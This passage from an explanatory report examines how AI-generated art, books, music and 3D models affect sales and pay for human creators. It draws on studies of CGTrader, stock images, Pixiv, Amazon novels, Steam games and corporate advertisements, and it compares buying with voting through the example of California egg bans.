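Buyers chose from the whole catalogue, not just from that year's uploads, so the low share of purchases that were AI models may not mean that buyers avoided them. CGTrader says listings grew by 18.5 percent. If the catalogue grew from 100 models to 118.5, sellers removed few models, and hardly any were AI-generated at the start, then about 3.3 of the 18.5 new models would be AI-generated. That is 2.7 percent of the catalogue at the end of the year and about 1.5 percent on average over the year. AI models made up 2.6 percent of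 purchases, so under these assumptions they would have sold at least as often as the average model.

That estimate could overstate demand for AI models, because a new model may sell better than one that has been on the site for ten years. Only a comparison of sales of AI and human models of the same age could show whether it does. CGTrader's figures do show that AI models' share of purchases rose from about 1 percent to about 3.5 percent during the year.

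Purchases and revenue both cover the whole catalogue, so comparing them is safer. On average, buyers paid about 42 percent as much for AI models as for other models. They may have been unwilling to pay more, or sellers may have set low prices because the AI models cost little to make.

The best evidence that buyers have reservations comes from CGTrader's customer survey. Twenty percent had tried AI and found it not good enough, 7 percent used it only with heavy editing, and 5 percent said it worked well. CGTrader's chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*) that buyers want high quality and therefore tend to prefer human-made models, "at least at this point". Because this preference is about quality, it could disappear when AI-made models improve.

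Human sellers can do badly even when AI-generated 3D models sell poorly. CGPress' *Artists report sales of 3D models are falling* (2026) describes significant drops in sales at CGTrader and its competitor TurboSquid. CGTrader reports that purchases rose 5.1 percent while the average price fell 9.7 percent, which implies that revenue fell by about 5 percent. Listings grew 18.5 percent, so revenue per listing fell by about a fifth.

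AI uploads can account for only part of that squeeze, because more than four in five new models weren't AI-generated. But some former customers may now generate their own models, which CGTrader's sales figures can't include.

### Stock images

Crowd-out is a fall in human artists' sales, attention or output caused by the arrival of AI-generated work. A drop in human sales after 2022 isn't enough to prove it, because demand might have fallen anyway. Researchers therefore compare the drop with the change over the same period in a similar market closed to AI-generated work, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If human sales fell by 30 percent where AI-generated work was allowed and by 10 percent where it wasn't, they attribute only the 20-point difference to AI.

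In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest platforms for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI-generated images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The platform excluded AI-generated images that feature brands, mainly because of copyright concerns, so AI images could compete in searches for "tennis ball" but not for "Starbucks".

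The researchers compared 1,445 unbranded search terms with 395 branded ones, using data on 3.3 million images. Once the platform accepted AI images, the number of new images per month under the unbranded terms more than doubled relative to the branded ones. The number of new non-AI images fell by 20 percent, and the number of artists supplying them by 22 percent.

Buyers took up the AI images. Total sales rose by about 48 percent, while sales of non-AI images fell by about 32 percent. (Goldberg and Lam's summary puts the rise in total sales at 39 percent, because it reads a logarithmic estimate of 0.39 directly as a percentage.)

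Each new non-AI image became less likely to sell, so a drop in the number of new images can't fully explain the fall in sales. Before the change, about 24 percent of new images in the unbranded markets sold, and AI's arrival lowered the rate for non-AI images by 5.6 percentage points. Their quality had not declined, so the most likely explanation is that some buyers chose AI images instead.

AI competition can't explain the whole decline in human output. Artists had already cut production of non-AI images by about 14 percent in the six months between the announcement and the new policy, when they had little AI work to compete with. Some probably left in protest or because they expected to lose business.

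The comparison would also exaggerate crowd-out if artists switched from tennis balls to photographing branded products. Goldberg and Lam checked for such spillovers by giving more weight to branded markets whose images were least like those in the unbranded markets, and got similar results.

The sales data showed only whether an image had ever sold, so a picture that sold fifty times counted the same as one that sold once. The results therefore don't measure how much income human artists lost.

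Many buyers on this platform knew whether they were choosing AI images, because they could see the AI labels and filter those images out. But they were often choosing for someone else. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) gives the example of a business that needs an image for a pamphlet.

### Illustrations on Pixiv

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied an audience making its own choices on Pixiv, the largest site for sharing art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. People can view pictures for free and bookmark the ones they like, and popular artists can earn money from subscriptions and commissions.

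On 3 October 2022 the company behind NovelAI, an AI writing service, launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style. A month later, AI accounted for about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of new comics. The generator worked poorly for comics because a character has to look the same in every panel. Kim and colleagues therefore compared illustrators with comic artists, using data up to March 2023.

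Illustrators already on the site uploaded 10.1 percent fewer posts after the launch, relative to comic artists. The drop was 14.3 percent for those who linked to places where they sold their work, and about 15 percent for the 1 percent who had posted most often. The least productive half posted about 7 percent more. Fewer than 1 in 200 of the established artists had switched to mainly AI work, so the influx of AI work came almost entirely from newcomers.

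Viewers' attention fell much more than uploads did. Each illustration received 28.5 to 32.4 percent fewer new bookmarks a month than it would have if its bookmarks had followed the trend for comics. The drop was larger for illustrations based on franchises where AI users had posted most heavily. This suggests that viewers moved to AI pictures, or at least that human pictures became harder to find among them. Some viewers may have moved from illustrations to comics, which would make the effect look larger than it was.

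Pixiv also shows how much the age of a work can distort a comparison. In Kim and colleagues' sample, AI illustrations received an average of 51 bookmarks a month and human ones 29, but many of the human ones were years old. Among illustrations no more than three months old, the human ones received 75 a month and the AI ones 63.

Bookmarks also miss some of what viewers want from artists. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) found that AI pictures on Pixiv received more bookmarks per view than human ones but only a small proportion of the comments. Viewers seem happy to save AI pictures but less inclined to talk to the people who post them.

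A fall in human uploads doesn't prove that the audience has left. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) studied DeviantArt, another art-sharing site, which introduced its own image generator in November 2022 and at first included members' work in the training data by default. Digital artists who didn't use AI then posted 21 percent less than expected, judging by makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts. But those who also used Instagram didn't post less there.

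Lin found no evidence that AI art had drawn viewers away from these artists. The artists were probably withholding their work because they feared imitation or were angry about the training. The drop in bookmarks on Pixiv is the better evidence of crowd-out, because viewers rather than artists decide what to bookmark.

### Self-published novels

Books come close to providing the fair comparison that CGTrader's figures lack. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 novels sold on Amazon, almost all of them self-published, and matched them with daily sales. The novels came out between January 2023 and March 2026 in genres such as romance, crime and fantasy. Readers were not told whether AI had written any of the text.

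The researchers counted a book as having "substantial AI text" if the detector flagged more than a quarter of its passages. Some of these books could be AI-assisted by this report's definition, since a person may have written most of the text. Books with substantial AI text made up 20 percent of titles but 12.1 percent of sales and 11.3 percent of revenue. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9 percent of titles and 71.7 percent of sales.

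These shares cover each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale, so older books had no extra time to sell. On average, a novel with substantial AI text sold a little over half as many copies as one with none.

Even so, the AI novels' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one earned $643,000 from about 80,000 sales.

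It is harder to show that these books took money from human writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. But their sample includes only books published since January 2023, so the first quarter contained only new releases, and the number of titles would have grown quickly even without AI.

The study's comparison of books released in different years is more convincing. In seven of eight genres, books with no detected AI text earned less in their first months if they were released in 2025 rather than 2023. Earnings rose by 35 percent in the remaining genre group, which includes fantasy and horror and is where AI arrived last and spread least. This pattern fits the idea that AI books crowd out human-written ones, but the study has no comparison market that AI couldn't enter, and genres differ in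 other ways. A surge of new human writers could also have lowered average earnings.

By contrast, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that AI had not displaced authors who were active before large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They also estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the difference between what readers would have paid and what they did pay, by 7 percent in 2025, even though AI books were of lower average quality, measured by how much people used them.

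The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Chakrabarty and colleagues averaged over all new books without AI text, including first novels by unknown authors. Authors with a following may have kept their readers while newcomers struggled to find any. Debut novelists now compete with many more new books. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*.

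### Why AI work sold in some markets and not in others

AI work competed successfully on both the stock-image platform and Pixiv, even though users could see which works were AI-generated, so a lack of labels doesn't explain the pattern well. It may have helped AI novels, but Chakrabarty and colleagues say they don't have the data to tell.

How people use the work explains more. A stock picture of a woman refuelling her car only has to look right for the few seconds a reader glances at it. A 3D model has to hold up when a game designer takes it apart, edits it and views it from every side. A model for 3D printing must also have a closed surface and the correct scale, or the print fails. A low price does little to make up for an afternoon spent repairing a model. Only about 4 percent of CGTrader's print customers say AI-generated models work well.

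Quality differs within markets, too. NovelAI's generator was good enough for single illustrations but not for comics. On the stock-image platform, production of non-AI images fell by about 23 percent in markets that didn't mainly feature people and by about 17 percent in those that did. The reason for this difference may be consent rather than quality, because the platform requires permission from anyone recognisable in a picture, which can be hard to get if an AI system invented the face.

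AI makes art cheaper to produce, but the buyer doesn't always benefit. A Deezer subscriber pays the same fee whichever songs she plays, and she already has access to more human recordings than she could hear in a lifetime. An AI song saves the uploader money but adds little to what the subscriber already had.

The stock-image platform also charged the same for AI and human pictures, but its customers had more to gain from AI images. Someone looking for an unusual subject might find no photographs of it, or find that other companies had already used the best picture. AI added variety, and sales grew proportionally more in the smaller markets, where buyers had fewer images to choose from.

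Readers of genre fiction may have a similar reason to try AI books, since many want another story of a kind they already like. Subscribers to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription, can try one at no extra cost. In genres with more books in the subscription, human-written novels had a smaller lead over AI ones.

These explanations fit the evidence, but no study has tested them against each other. The results also measure different things, so a 32 percent fall in images sold and a 10.1 percent fall in uploads don't show that AI hurt photographers three times as much as illustrators.

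### AI music that listeners don't know they have

In the 2026 survey by Deezer and Ipsos, 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer also checked the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services that October, and 57 percent had at least one fully AI-generated track.

Nobody checked the playlists of the people who took the survey, so the two figures describe different groups. If the groups were alike, though, at least 31 percent of people would have AI music without knowing it, because 74 percent would think they had no AI tracks and only 43 percent would actually have none. The share could be as high as 57 percent if everyone with an AI track believed they had none.

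The groups probably differed. People who move their playlists to a new service may care more about music than the average user and have saved more songs, which would give them more chances to have saved an AI track. Some may have chosen Deezer because they dislike AI music, and the mix of countries may also differ.

Having just one AI track is also enough to be counted in the 57 percent. If 1 in every 200 songs that people save were AI-generated, a person with 170 saved songs would have about a 57 percent chance of owning at least one. If it were 1 in 1,000, someone with about 850 songs would have the same chance. The 57 percent could therefore be correct even if AI music is a tiny part of what people play. The figure also depends heavily on the accuracy of Deezer's detector. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 human song in 1,000 would find "AI music" in most collections of 850 songs, even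 if none of them contained any.

Whatever the exact number, many people have evidently saved AI songs that they thought were sung by humans. Their choice therefore shows only that they like how the songs sound.

When it is easy to find out whether a work is AI-generated, not knowing can be a sign of indifference. A listener who suspects that a singer is artificial but doesn't tap on the song to find out apparently doesn't care enough to check. Most people who read an unlabelled novel or listen on a service that doesn't mark AI music are in a different position. They may not suspect that AI was involved, and if they do, they may have no quick way to check.

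Deezer's new customers could provide a better test. Deezer labels albums that contain AI-generated music, so people who transfer their playlists from another service may learn for the first time that some of their music is AI-generated. The company could compare how many stop playing an AI track after seeing its label with how many stop playing a human track they transferred on the same day. If most kept listening to the AI tracks, it would be evidence that they don't mind.

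### How a market can grow while most people object

Even if every buyer knew which works were AI-generated, rising sales of those works wouldn't show that most people approve of them. Suppose 100 readers each buy 10 human-written novels a year. When AI novels go on sale, 60 of the readers refuse to buy them. The other 40 don't mind them, and because AI novels are cheap and plentiful, each now buys 6 AI novels and 7 human-written ones a year.

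| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written novels bought by the 60 who refuse | 600 | 600 |
| Human-written novels bought by the other 40 | 400 | 280 |
| AI novels bought by the other 40 | 0 | 240 |
| All novels sold | 1,000 | 1,120 |

AI novels have gone from zero to 21 percent of sales, and the whole market has grown by 12 percent. A trade magazine could report that readers are embracing AI fiction, while a pollster finds that most readers reject it. The readers all answered the pollster honestly, and those who object have not bought any AI books.

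The willing group can be much smaller if its members buy a lot. Let *m* be the share of readers who will buy AI novels, *k* the number of books each of them buys for every one that another reader buys, and *a* the share of their purchases that are AI novels. AI's share of all sales is then *mka*/(*mk* + 1 − *m*). If 20 percent of readers are willing, buy three times as many books as the others, and choose AI novels for half of their purchases, AI novels again take 21 percent of sales, even if the other 80 percent of readers boycott AI.

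That is close to the share that AI novels held on Amazon in the spring of 2026. The arithmetic doesn't show that most Amazon readers object, because a public mildly content with AI could produce the same sales. To distinguish the two cases, one would need to know how many people bought AI books and whether they knew the books were AI-generated, as well as how many books they bought.

The Christie's auction of AI art sold 28 of its 34 lots, so it had at most 28 buyers, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (van Heerden, 2025). One work by Refik Anadol brought in $277,200, or 38 percent of the total.

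The minority's purchases can still affect everyone else. In the example, human writers sell 12 percent fewer books even though the 60 objectors buy as many as before. Some writers might give up as a result, leaving the objectors with less to choose from. Something similar has already happened with stock images. Goldberg and Lam found that AI accounted for almost all new production in some niche markets, where a buyer who wants a new picture by a human photographer may now struggle to find one.

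## Why firms adopt AI art that their customers say they dislike

Companies buy much of the art that people see and hear, including advertisements, packaging, book covers, video game art and the music in shops. Economists call such art an input because the company uses it to make or sell something else. Someone shopping for tea can't choose the picture on the box separately from the tea.

A customer who dislikes the AI art on a box of tea can object by switching brands, but then she gives up a tea she likes over a picture she will throw away. A company considering AI art therefore needs to know how many customers would leave, which may be far fewer than the number who tell pollsters they dislike it.

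### Weighing the saving against lost customers

Suppose a tea company sells $1 million worth of tea a year and makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. It could save $18,000 by generating the pictures on its boxes instead of paying an illustrator. The company gains from the switch if:

*cost saved > sales × profit margin × share of customers who notice × share of those who object × share of objectors who leave*

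If 10 percent of customers notice the AI art, 40 percent of those object, and 10 percent of the objectors leave, the company loses 0.4 percent of its customers and $1,200 in profit. After the $18,000 saving from using AI art, it is still $16,800 better off. It would have to lose 6 percent of its customers, 15 times as many, to cancel out the saving.

An objection rate of 40 percent isn't extreme, since 49 percent of Americans in Gallup's poll had a negative view of businesses using AI to create advertisements. If the customers who don't notice have the same opinions as those who do, 40 percent of this company's customers dislike what it did, and only 1 in 100 of them leaves.

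Changing one of the other assumptions doesn't reverse the decision. Four percent of customers would leave if a label made everyone notice, or if only 10 percent noticed but every objector among them left. Either way, the company would lose $12,000 in profit, less than it saved. But a label would make the decision much riskier, because the company would lose money overall if more than 15 percent of objectors left. Without a label, it would come out ahead even if every objector who noticed left.

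The formula assumes that the customers who leave spend as much as those who stay, and it counts only one year's profit. A customer who leaves for good costs the company more than that, but the company may also save on illustration every year.

Large companies have more to lose relative to the saving. If a company with $100 million in sales and the same margin saved $18,000 on one set of pictures, losing just 0.06 percent of its customers would cancel the saving. A large company therefore needs much larger savings or some confidence that almost nobody will leave.

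### How widely creative workers use AI, and when refusing pays

Surveys of creative workers find that AI is already common in commercial art. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) reports on nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the United States, Britain and Japan. Among those who do each task, 83 percent use AI for brainstorming and 74 percent for preparing final work, such as adjusting sizes and formats. Adobe sells AI tools, and its respondents were far keener on AI than the visual artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed. But even in Adobe's survey, illustrators were among the most cautious.

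*AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) reports that 36 percent of more than 2,300 video game professionals surveyed for the 2026 Game Developers Conference used AI tools in their work. Fifty-two percent thought generative AI was harming the industry, up from 18 percent two years earlier, so its use does not depend on workers' approval either. These surveys cover AI assistance as well as AI-generated work, and tools for writing or planning as well as for pictures.

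Refusing to use AI can be profitable if it attracts customers. Assuming that using AI would have lost the tea company 0.4 percent of its customers, the company would have to raise sales by 5.6 percent to make up for the $18,000 it didn't save. That is a large increase to expect from a claim about a tea box. A fashion house may find it easier to attract customers this way, because its customers already pay for craftsmanship. Prada ran a hand-drawn holiday campaign in 2026, which Creative Bloq's *Prada's hand-drawn holiday campaign is an utter joy* presented as a lesson for Coca-Cola.

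### Coca-Cola's holiday advertisements

In 2024 and 2025, Coca-Cola used AI to remake "Holidays Are Coming", its long-running Christmas advertisement about a convoy of red trucks. For the 2025 version, the studio Silverside AI reportedly worked from 70,000 generated clips. The company gained speed as well as any cost savings, since such an advertisement now takes only about a month to make, according to BusinessNow.mt.

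Many people online disliked Coca-Cola's 2025 holiday advertisement. A student business paper at Seton Hall University reports an estimated 10,000 likes and 160,000 dislikes on YouTube. Marketing-Interactive's *Coca-Cola's 2025 AI-driven holiday ad draws mixed reactions* cites the media analysis firm CARMA, which found that the positive share of online conversations fell from 23.8 to 10.2 percent after the launch, while the negative share barely changed, from 31.4 to 32 percent. The advertisement seems to have reduced the share of praise without much increasing the share of hostility, although some of the added neutral conversation may have been news about the controversy.

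Ordinary viewers reacted very differently in a test by System1, a company that measures emotional responses to advertisements. *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love* reports that System1's panel gave the 2025 version 5.9 stars, the highest possible score. A few viewers criticised the AI, but most enjoyed the cartoon about animals watching trucks go by. The 2024 version also scored 5.9, and MediaPost reports that System1 hadn't told those viewers that AI made it.

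Both the criticism and the test scores can be accurate. People who vote on a YouTube video have often gone looking for it, sometimes because they heard about a controversy, whereas System1's panel is closer to an audience that sees an advertisement between television programmes. The test suggests that few viewers notice the AI or care about it. It doesn't show how they would have reacted if told it was there, and System1 thought Coca-Cola was wise not to mention AI in the advertisement.

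None of these figures measures sales of Coke. A person can dislike a video and still buy the drink. But an advertisement can fail without driving anyone away, because companies pay for advertisements to bring in sales. If a filmed version would have brought in $1 million more profit from sales than the AI version, Coca-Cola would have to subtract that $1 million from its production savings, even if it kept every existing customer.

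For the 2026 holiday season, Coca-Cola moved away from AI-generated ads and launched "Enjoy Joy", a set of American advertisements about family and friends. Kelly (2026), in *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign*, connects the change to the backlash, and Reason Why's *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026) attributes it to the public's lukewarm response. That explanation is plausible, but the Coca-Cola vice president quoted by Reason Why talks about tradition and does not mention AI.

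Coca-Cola has continued to use AI. In June it announced a World Cup series of more than 200 clips, which it described as AI-powered (Coca-Cola, 2026). In October, *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show* (Foley, 2026) criticised an AI-made advertisement for Fanta, another of the company's brands.

The occasion may affect how much customers mind AI art in an advertisement. The University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026) describes research by Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee, who advise companies to use AI only where it suits an advertisement's purpose and theme. An artificial look is probably a bigger problem in a Christmas advertisement meant to feel warm than in one for Halloween.

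### Games that disclose AI

Video games are a better test than Coca-Cola's advertisements of what happens when customers can find out that a product uses AI art. Since January 2024, Valve has required developers to disclose AI-generated content on each game's page in its online store, Steam.

The research firm Quantic Foundry (2025) surveyed 1,799 gamers and found that 85 percent had a negative attitude to generative AI in games, including 63 percent who chose the most negative answer. Respondents objected most to its use for art, music and writing. They had volunteered for extra questions after taking a survey about why they play, so they probably care more about games than the average player.

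Developers have adopted AI anyway. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, fragwyz checked 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. By mid-2026, about one in three new games carried an AI disclosure. These games made up roughly 10 to 27 percent of estimated sales in late 2025 and 2026, but the two most successful often earned half or more of the group's quarterly revenue. The figures are rough because fragwyz estimated sales by assuming about 30 copies sold for each player review.

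Many developers have little to lose by using AI. By fragwyz's estimate, the median game with at least one review earns about $300. That wouldn't pay for much illustration, so many of these developers may not be replacing an artist.

Games that disclose AI use are less likely to succeed. Among games launched in the same month, those with AI disclosures were about 55 percent as likely as the others to reach 100 reviews. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* describes a separate analysis by Ross Burton of Game Oracle, who studied 9,879 games released between January and October 2025. He found that games disclosing AI use received about 53 percent fewer reviews than others with similar publishers, developers and genres.

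If the disclosure caused that whole drop and sales fell in proportion to reviews, using AI would cost any developer with a promising game a lot of money. A game that would otherwise have earned $300,000 in profit would earn $159,000 less, so AI would have to save the developer more than that to be worth using.

The disclosure probably didn't cause the whole drop. Before Burton adjusted for differences between games, games without AI had only slightly more reviews, so the 53 percent figure depends heavily on the adjustments. A developer who can't afford an artist probably can't afford much marketing either. Effort may matter too, since developers who write very short disclosures may also have put little work into their games. Fragwyz found that 35 percent of the disclosures for failed AI games were a single line of ten words or fewer, compared with 13 percent for successful ones.

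Players who buy games that disclose AI seem to like them about as much as other games. In a sample that Madanamootoo and Alla checked, the median game with a disclosure had 85.9 percent positive reviews, which is typical for Steam. (Madanamootoo co-founded an AI platform for game developers, but the review data are public.) The score leaves out players who saw the disclosure and didn't buy. Some buyers do object. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic, 2026) found more criticism of AI in the negative reviews of games that disclosed it.

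A few games have sold very well despite players' objections. *Arc Raiders* became a surprise hit even as its developer complained of a "sensational" backlash against AI, according to Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026). Someone whose friends all play the same online game may object strongly to its use of AI and still play, because another game with human voices or drawings isn't a close substitute.

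Disclosure also covers only part of what studios do with AI. PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see* reports that Valve's current form concerns content "consumed by players", not tools developers use behind the scenes. A studio that generates early sketches instead of hiring a concept artist, and has its staff paint the finished scenes, may have nothing to disclose. Its customers then can't tell that AI replaced an artist, so they can't penalize the studio for it.

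### When companies back down

McDonald's Netherlands released a 45-second AI-generated Christmas advertisement in December 2025 and removed it three days later. The New Daily's *McDonald’s drops ‘creepy’ AI Christmas ad after viewer backlash* (2025) reports that the company called the episode "an important learning". But many viewers may also have disliked the advertisement's theme, which was how stressful Christmas is. McDonald's did not mention AI in the statement published by BNN Bloomberg (2025), but it did say that many of its customers love the season.

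The company had little reason to keep defending the advertisement, because it had already paid for the production and could take the video down cheaply. A company that had printed an unpopular picture on a million boxes would have to destroy the boxes or wait for the criticism to fade.

Protest did more damage to *Postal: Bullet Paradise*, a shooting game that the publisher Running With Scissors announced on 3 December 2025. Players accused its developer, Goonswarm Games, of using AI art in the trailer, and the publisher cancelled the game within two days. It said the accusations had "caused extreme damage to our brand", according to PCGamesN's *New Postal spinoff axed immediately as publisher is "overwhelmed" by gen-AI backlash* (2025).

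Goonswarm then closed. The studio maintains that players accused it by mistake, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Postal game developer shuts down after its project was cancelled*. mxdwn reports that the studio later confirmed using AI in promotional material.

Running With Scissors had sales of the whole *Postal* series to protect. Losing even 2 percent of the series' customers could have cost the publisher more than the new game was likely to earn. It could limit the damage by dropping the game, but the game was Goonswarm's entire business.

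These cases show that protest can change a company's decision, but not how often it does. News outlets report a withdrawn advertisement or a cancelled game, but few people hear about it when an AI-generated picture on a tea box draws no complaints.

### Artists' pay and employment

If companies were replacing artists on a large scale, artists' pay or employment should fall, especially in occupations where AI can do much of the work. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) looks for this pattern in American data from 2017 to 2024. It ranks artistic occupations by the share of their tasks that a large language model could do or help with, then compares how pay and employment changed in more and less exposed occupations after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

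Pay did not fall noticeably in the more exposed occupations. Most estimates were close to zero, and some were slightly positive. The results for employment were less clear, because only some versions of the analysis found weaker growth in these occupations in 2023.

In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis argues that AI has so far changed how artists work more than it has replaced them. Artists mostly reported using it for early tasks such as drafting and developing ideas. Hours worked also rose in occupations more exposed to AI, which could mean artists were trying more versions of each work. But that increase began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so AI can't easily explain how the rise started.

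The study is good evidence against a general collapse in artists' pay by 2024. It is weaker evidence about illustrators, because it measures exposure to language models, not image generators. It also compares occupations with each other, so it can't detect a loss that affects them all equally. And the data end two years ago, before much of the improvement in the systems companies now use.

The best early evidence on freelance illustration comes from China. In October 2022, hackers leaked NovelAI's anime-style image generator, which suddenly made such images almost free to produce. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) used 197,068 records from a large Chinese commission platform to compare orders for anime characters with orders for wallpapers, which the leak did not affect.

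They report that the average price fell by 64 percent, orders rose by 121 percent and total revenue rose by 56 percent. These can't all be ordinary percentages, because 2.21 times as many orders at 36 percent of the price would reduce revenue by 20 percent. The figures are almost exactly consistent as logarithmic estimates, which add up instead of multiplying (−0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57). If so, the average price fell by about 47 percent, orders rose by about 235 percent and revenue rose by about 75 percent.

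Most of the growth came from cheap orders by individuals. Companies' orders stayed fairly stable in price, number and revenue, so there was little sign that companies had stopped hiring illustrators. Artists who had joined the platform before the leak won 97 percent of later orders. An artist whose prices fell by 47 percent would still have had to complete almost twice as many commissions to earn as much, which may have been easy for artists who used the generator but impossible for those who refused.

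The records end in February 2023, when image generators were far less capable and companies had only had four months to change their habits. The study shows that cheaper production can create new demand for artists, but it can't show whether companies would still hire them in 2026.

### How small averages can hide large losses

Artists describe a much worse market than the national figures show. Many artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey reported losing income, but that is compatible with an average effect near zero.

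Suppose 100 illustrators each earn $50,000 a year. Ten of them draw generic pictures for websites, and AI cuts their income in half. The other 90 use AI to work faster and earn 5 percent more. The ten lose $250,000 in total and the 90 gain $225,000, so average income falls by only 0.5 percent, too little for most studies to detect. If the ten then leave illustration, the average among those who remain is $52,500. A study comparing illustrators' average pay before and after would find a 5 percent rise, even though a tenth of the original illustrators had lost their livelihood in the field.

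Exposure to AI varies widely across the arts. On the index that Makridis used, music directors and composers score about 0.70, special effects artists and animators 0.54, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04, according to Gallup's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*. American employment statistics group illustrators with painters and sculptors, so a fall in orders for magazine drawings could go unnoticed if the market for oil portraits held steady. The fall in sales of non-AI stock images that Goldberg and Lam found would also barely show in national figures, because most American artists don't earn their living from stock images.

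Layoffs are an incomplete measure too. The video game industry lost about 44,000 jobs between 2022 and 2025, according to Madanamootoo and Alla. In the 2026 conference survey, only 6 percent of professionals affected by layoffs said their company had given AI as a reason. Some companies may have preferred to cite restructuring or budgets, but the layoffs began before most studios were using generative AI.

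Much commercial art is freelance work, which a company can stop buying without laying anyone off. If a tea company uses AI to illustrate its next set of boxes, the illustrator who drew the last set keeps her occupation and her other clients, and she may never learn that she lost a commission.

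## Why the same person may buy AI art and vote to restrict it

A shopper who buys tea in a box with an AI-generated picture may also support a law to protect illustrators. A purchase and a vote decide different things, so buying the tea doesn't prove that she is a hypocrite or that she doesn't care about illustrators. Researchers have studied this combination of buying a product and voting to restrict it most closely with eggs.

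In 2008, 63 percent of California voters backed a ban on small cages for egg-laying hens. *Why don't people vote like they shop?*, by the agricultural economist Lusk, reports that about 90 to 95 percent of the eggs Californians bought at the time came from hens in such cages. The vote-buy gap, which is the difference between the share of people who vote to restrict a product and the share who avoid buying it, was therefore more than 50 percentage points.

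### Californians and their eggs

The 2008 measure applied only to farms in California, so shoppers could still have bought eggs from caged hens in other states. Ten years later, Proposition 12, which required every egg sold in the state to come from a cage-free hen, also passed with 63 percent of the vote. Cage-free eggs already cost about $1 more per dozen than ordinary ones and made up only 25 percent of sales, according to Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*. Using similar retail data, Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, put the cage-free share at about 15 percent and the average vote-buy gap at 47 points.

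Vukina and colleagues describe another gap between votes and purchases. In Michigan in 1976, 64 percent of voters supported compulsory deposits on drink containers. At the time, returnable containers accounted for less than 15 percent of beer purchases and less than 25 percent of soft drink purchases.

Statewide figures don't prove that the same people bought eggs from caged hens and voted to ban the cages. Vegans can vote for a ban without ever buying eggs, and a family of six counts for more in egg sales than someone who lives alone. Some shoppers may also not have known that their eggs came from caged hens.

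When Lusk asked members of the public to explain the 2008 gap between how people voted on hen housing and which eggs they bought, 46 percent had no clear answer. Twenty-seven percent thought shoppers lacked information, 14 percent pointed to the price of cage-free eggs, and 8 percent thought people act as citizens when they vote and as consumers when they shop. Many economists favour the explanation that buying one carton does little for hens while a vote could change how every farm keeps them, but hardly anyone gave it.

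### A vote on cookies

In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) looked for the gap in individuals, using real food and money. Participants could buy a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with eggs from caged hens, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted in groups on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for all members. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

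In the basic version of the experiment, about 80 percent of the people who had just chosen a snack made with eggs from caged hens voted to ban such snacks. The gap between votes and purchases therefore can't come only from comparing voters with a different group of shoppers.

Not knowing what they are buying seems to explain part of the gap between how people vote and how they shop. But according to Lusk's *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, the share voting for the ban was 15 to 20 points higher than the cage-free share of purchases even when researchers clearly told participants which eggs were in each cookie. Ignorance may matter more for AI art, since many people have AI songs in their playlists without knowing it. Some of them might stop listening if they found out, and their not knowing is enough to explain why they haven't yet, without any theory about voting.

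Paul and colleagues also varied group size, from about five people to about fifty. If people vote for a ban because it helps more hens than their own purchase could, the gap should be larger in the groups of fifty, but it was larger in the small groups. They concluded there was "little evidence" for this explanation.

That result is the best evidence against the idea that people vote differently from how they shop because a vote can achieve things a purchase can't. It isn't decisive, because fifty cookies contain so few eggs that neither ban would have done much for any hen, and people may vote differently when millions of hens are at stake. But if people were weighing the benefit to hens against the price, it is hard to see why so many would vote to ban a handful of cookies.

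Lusk suggests that people may have more public-minded preferences when they vote and more selfish ones when they shop, but admits that this explanation isn't very satisfying. Alternatively, some people may gladly pay extra for a good cause as long as everyone around them has to pay too, which would make a ban attractive even in a group of five.

### What the egg ban was worth to voters

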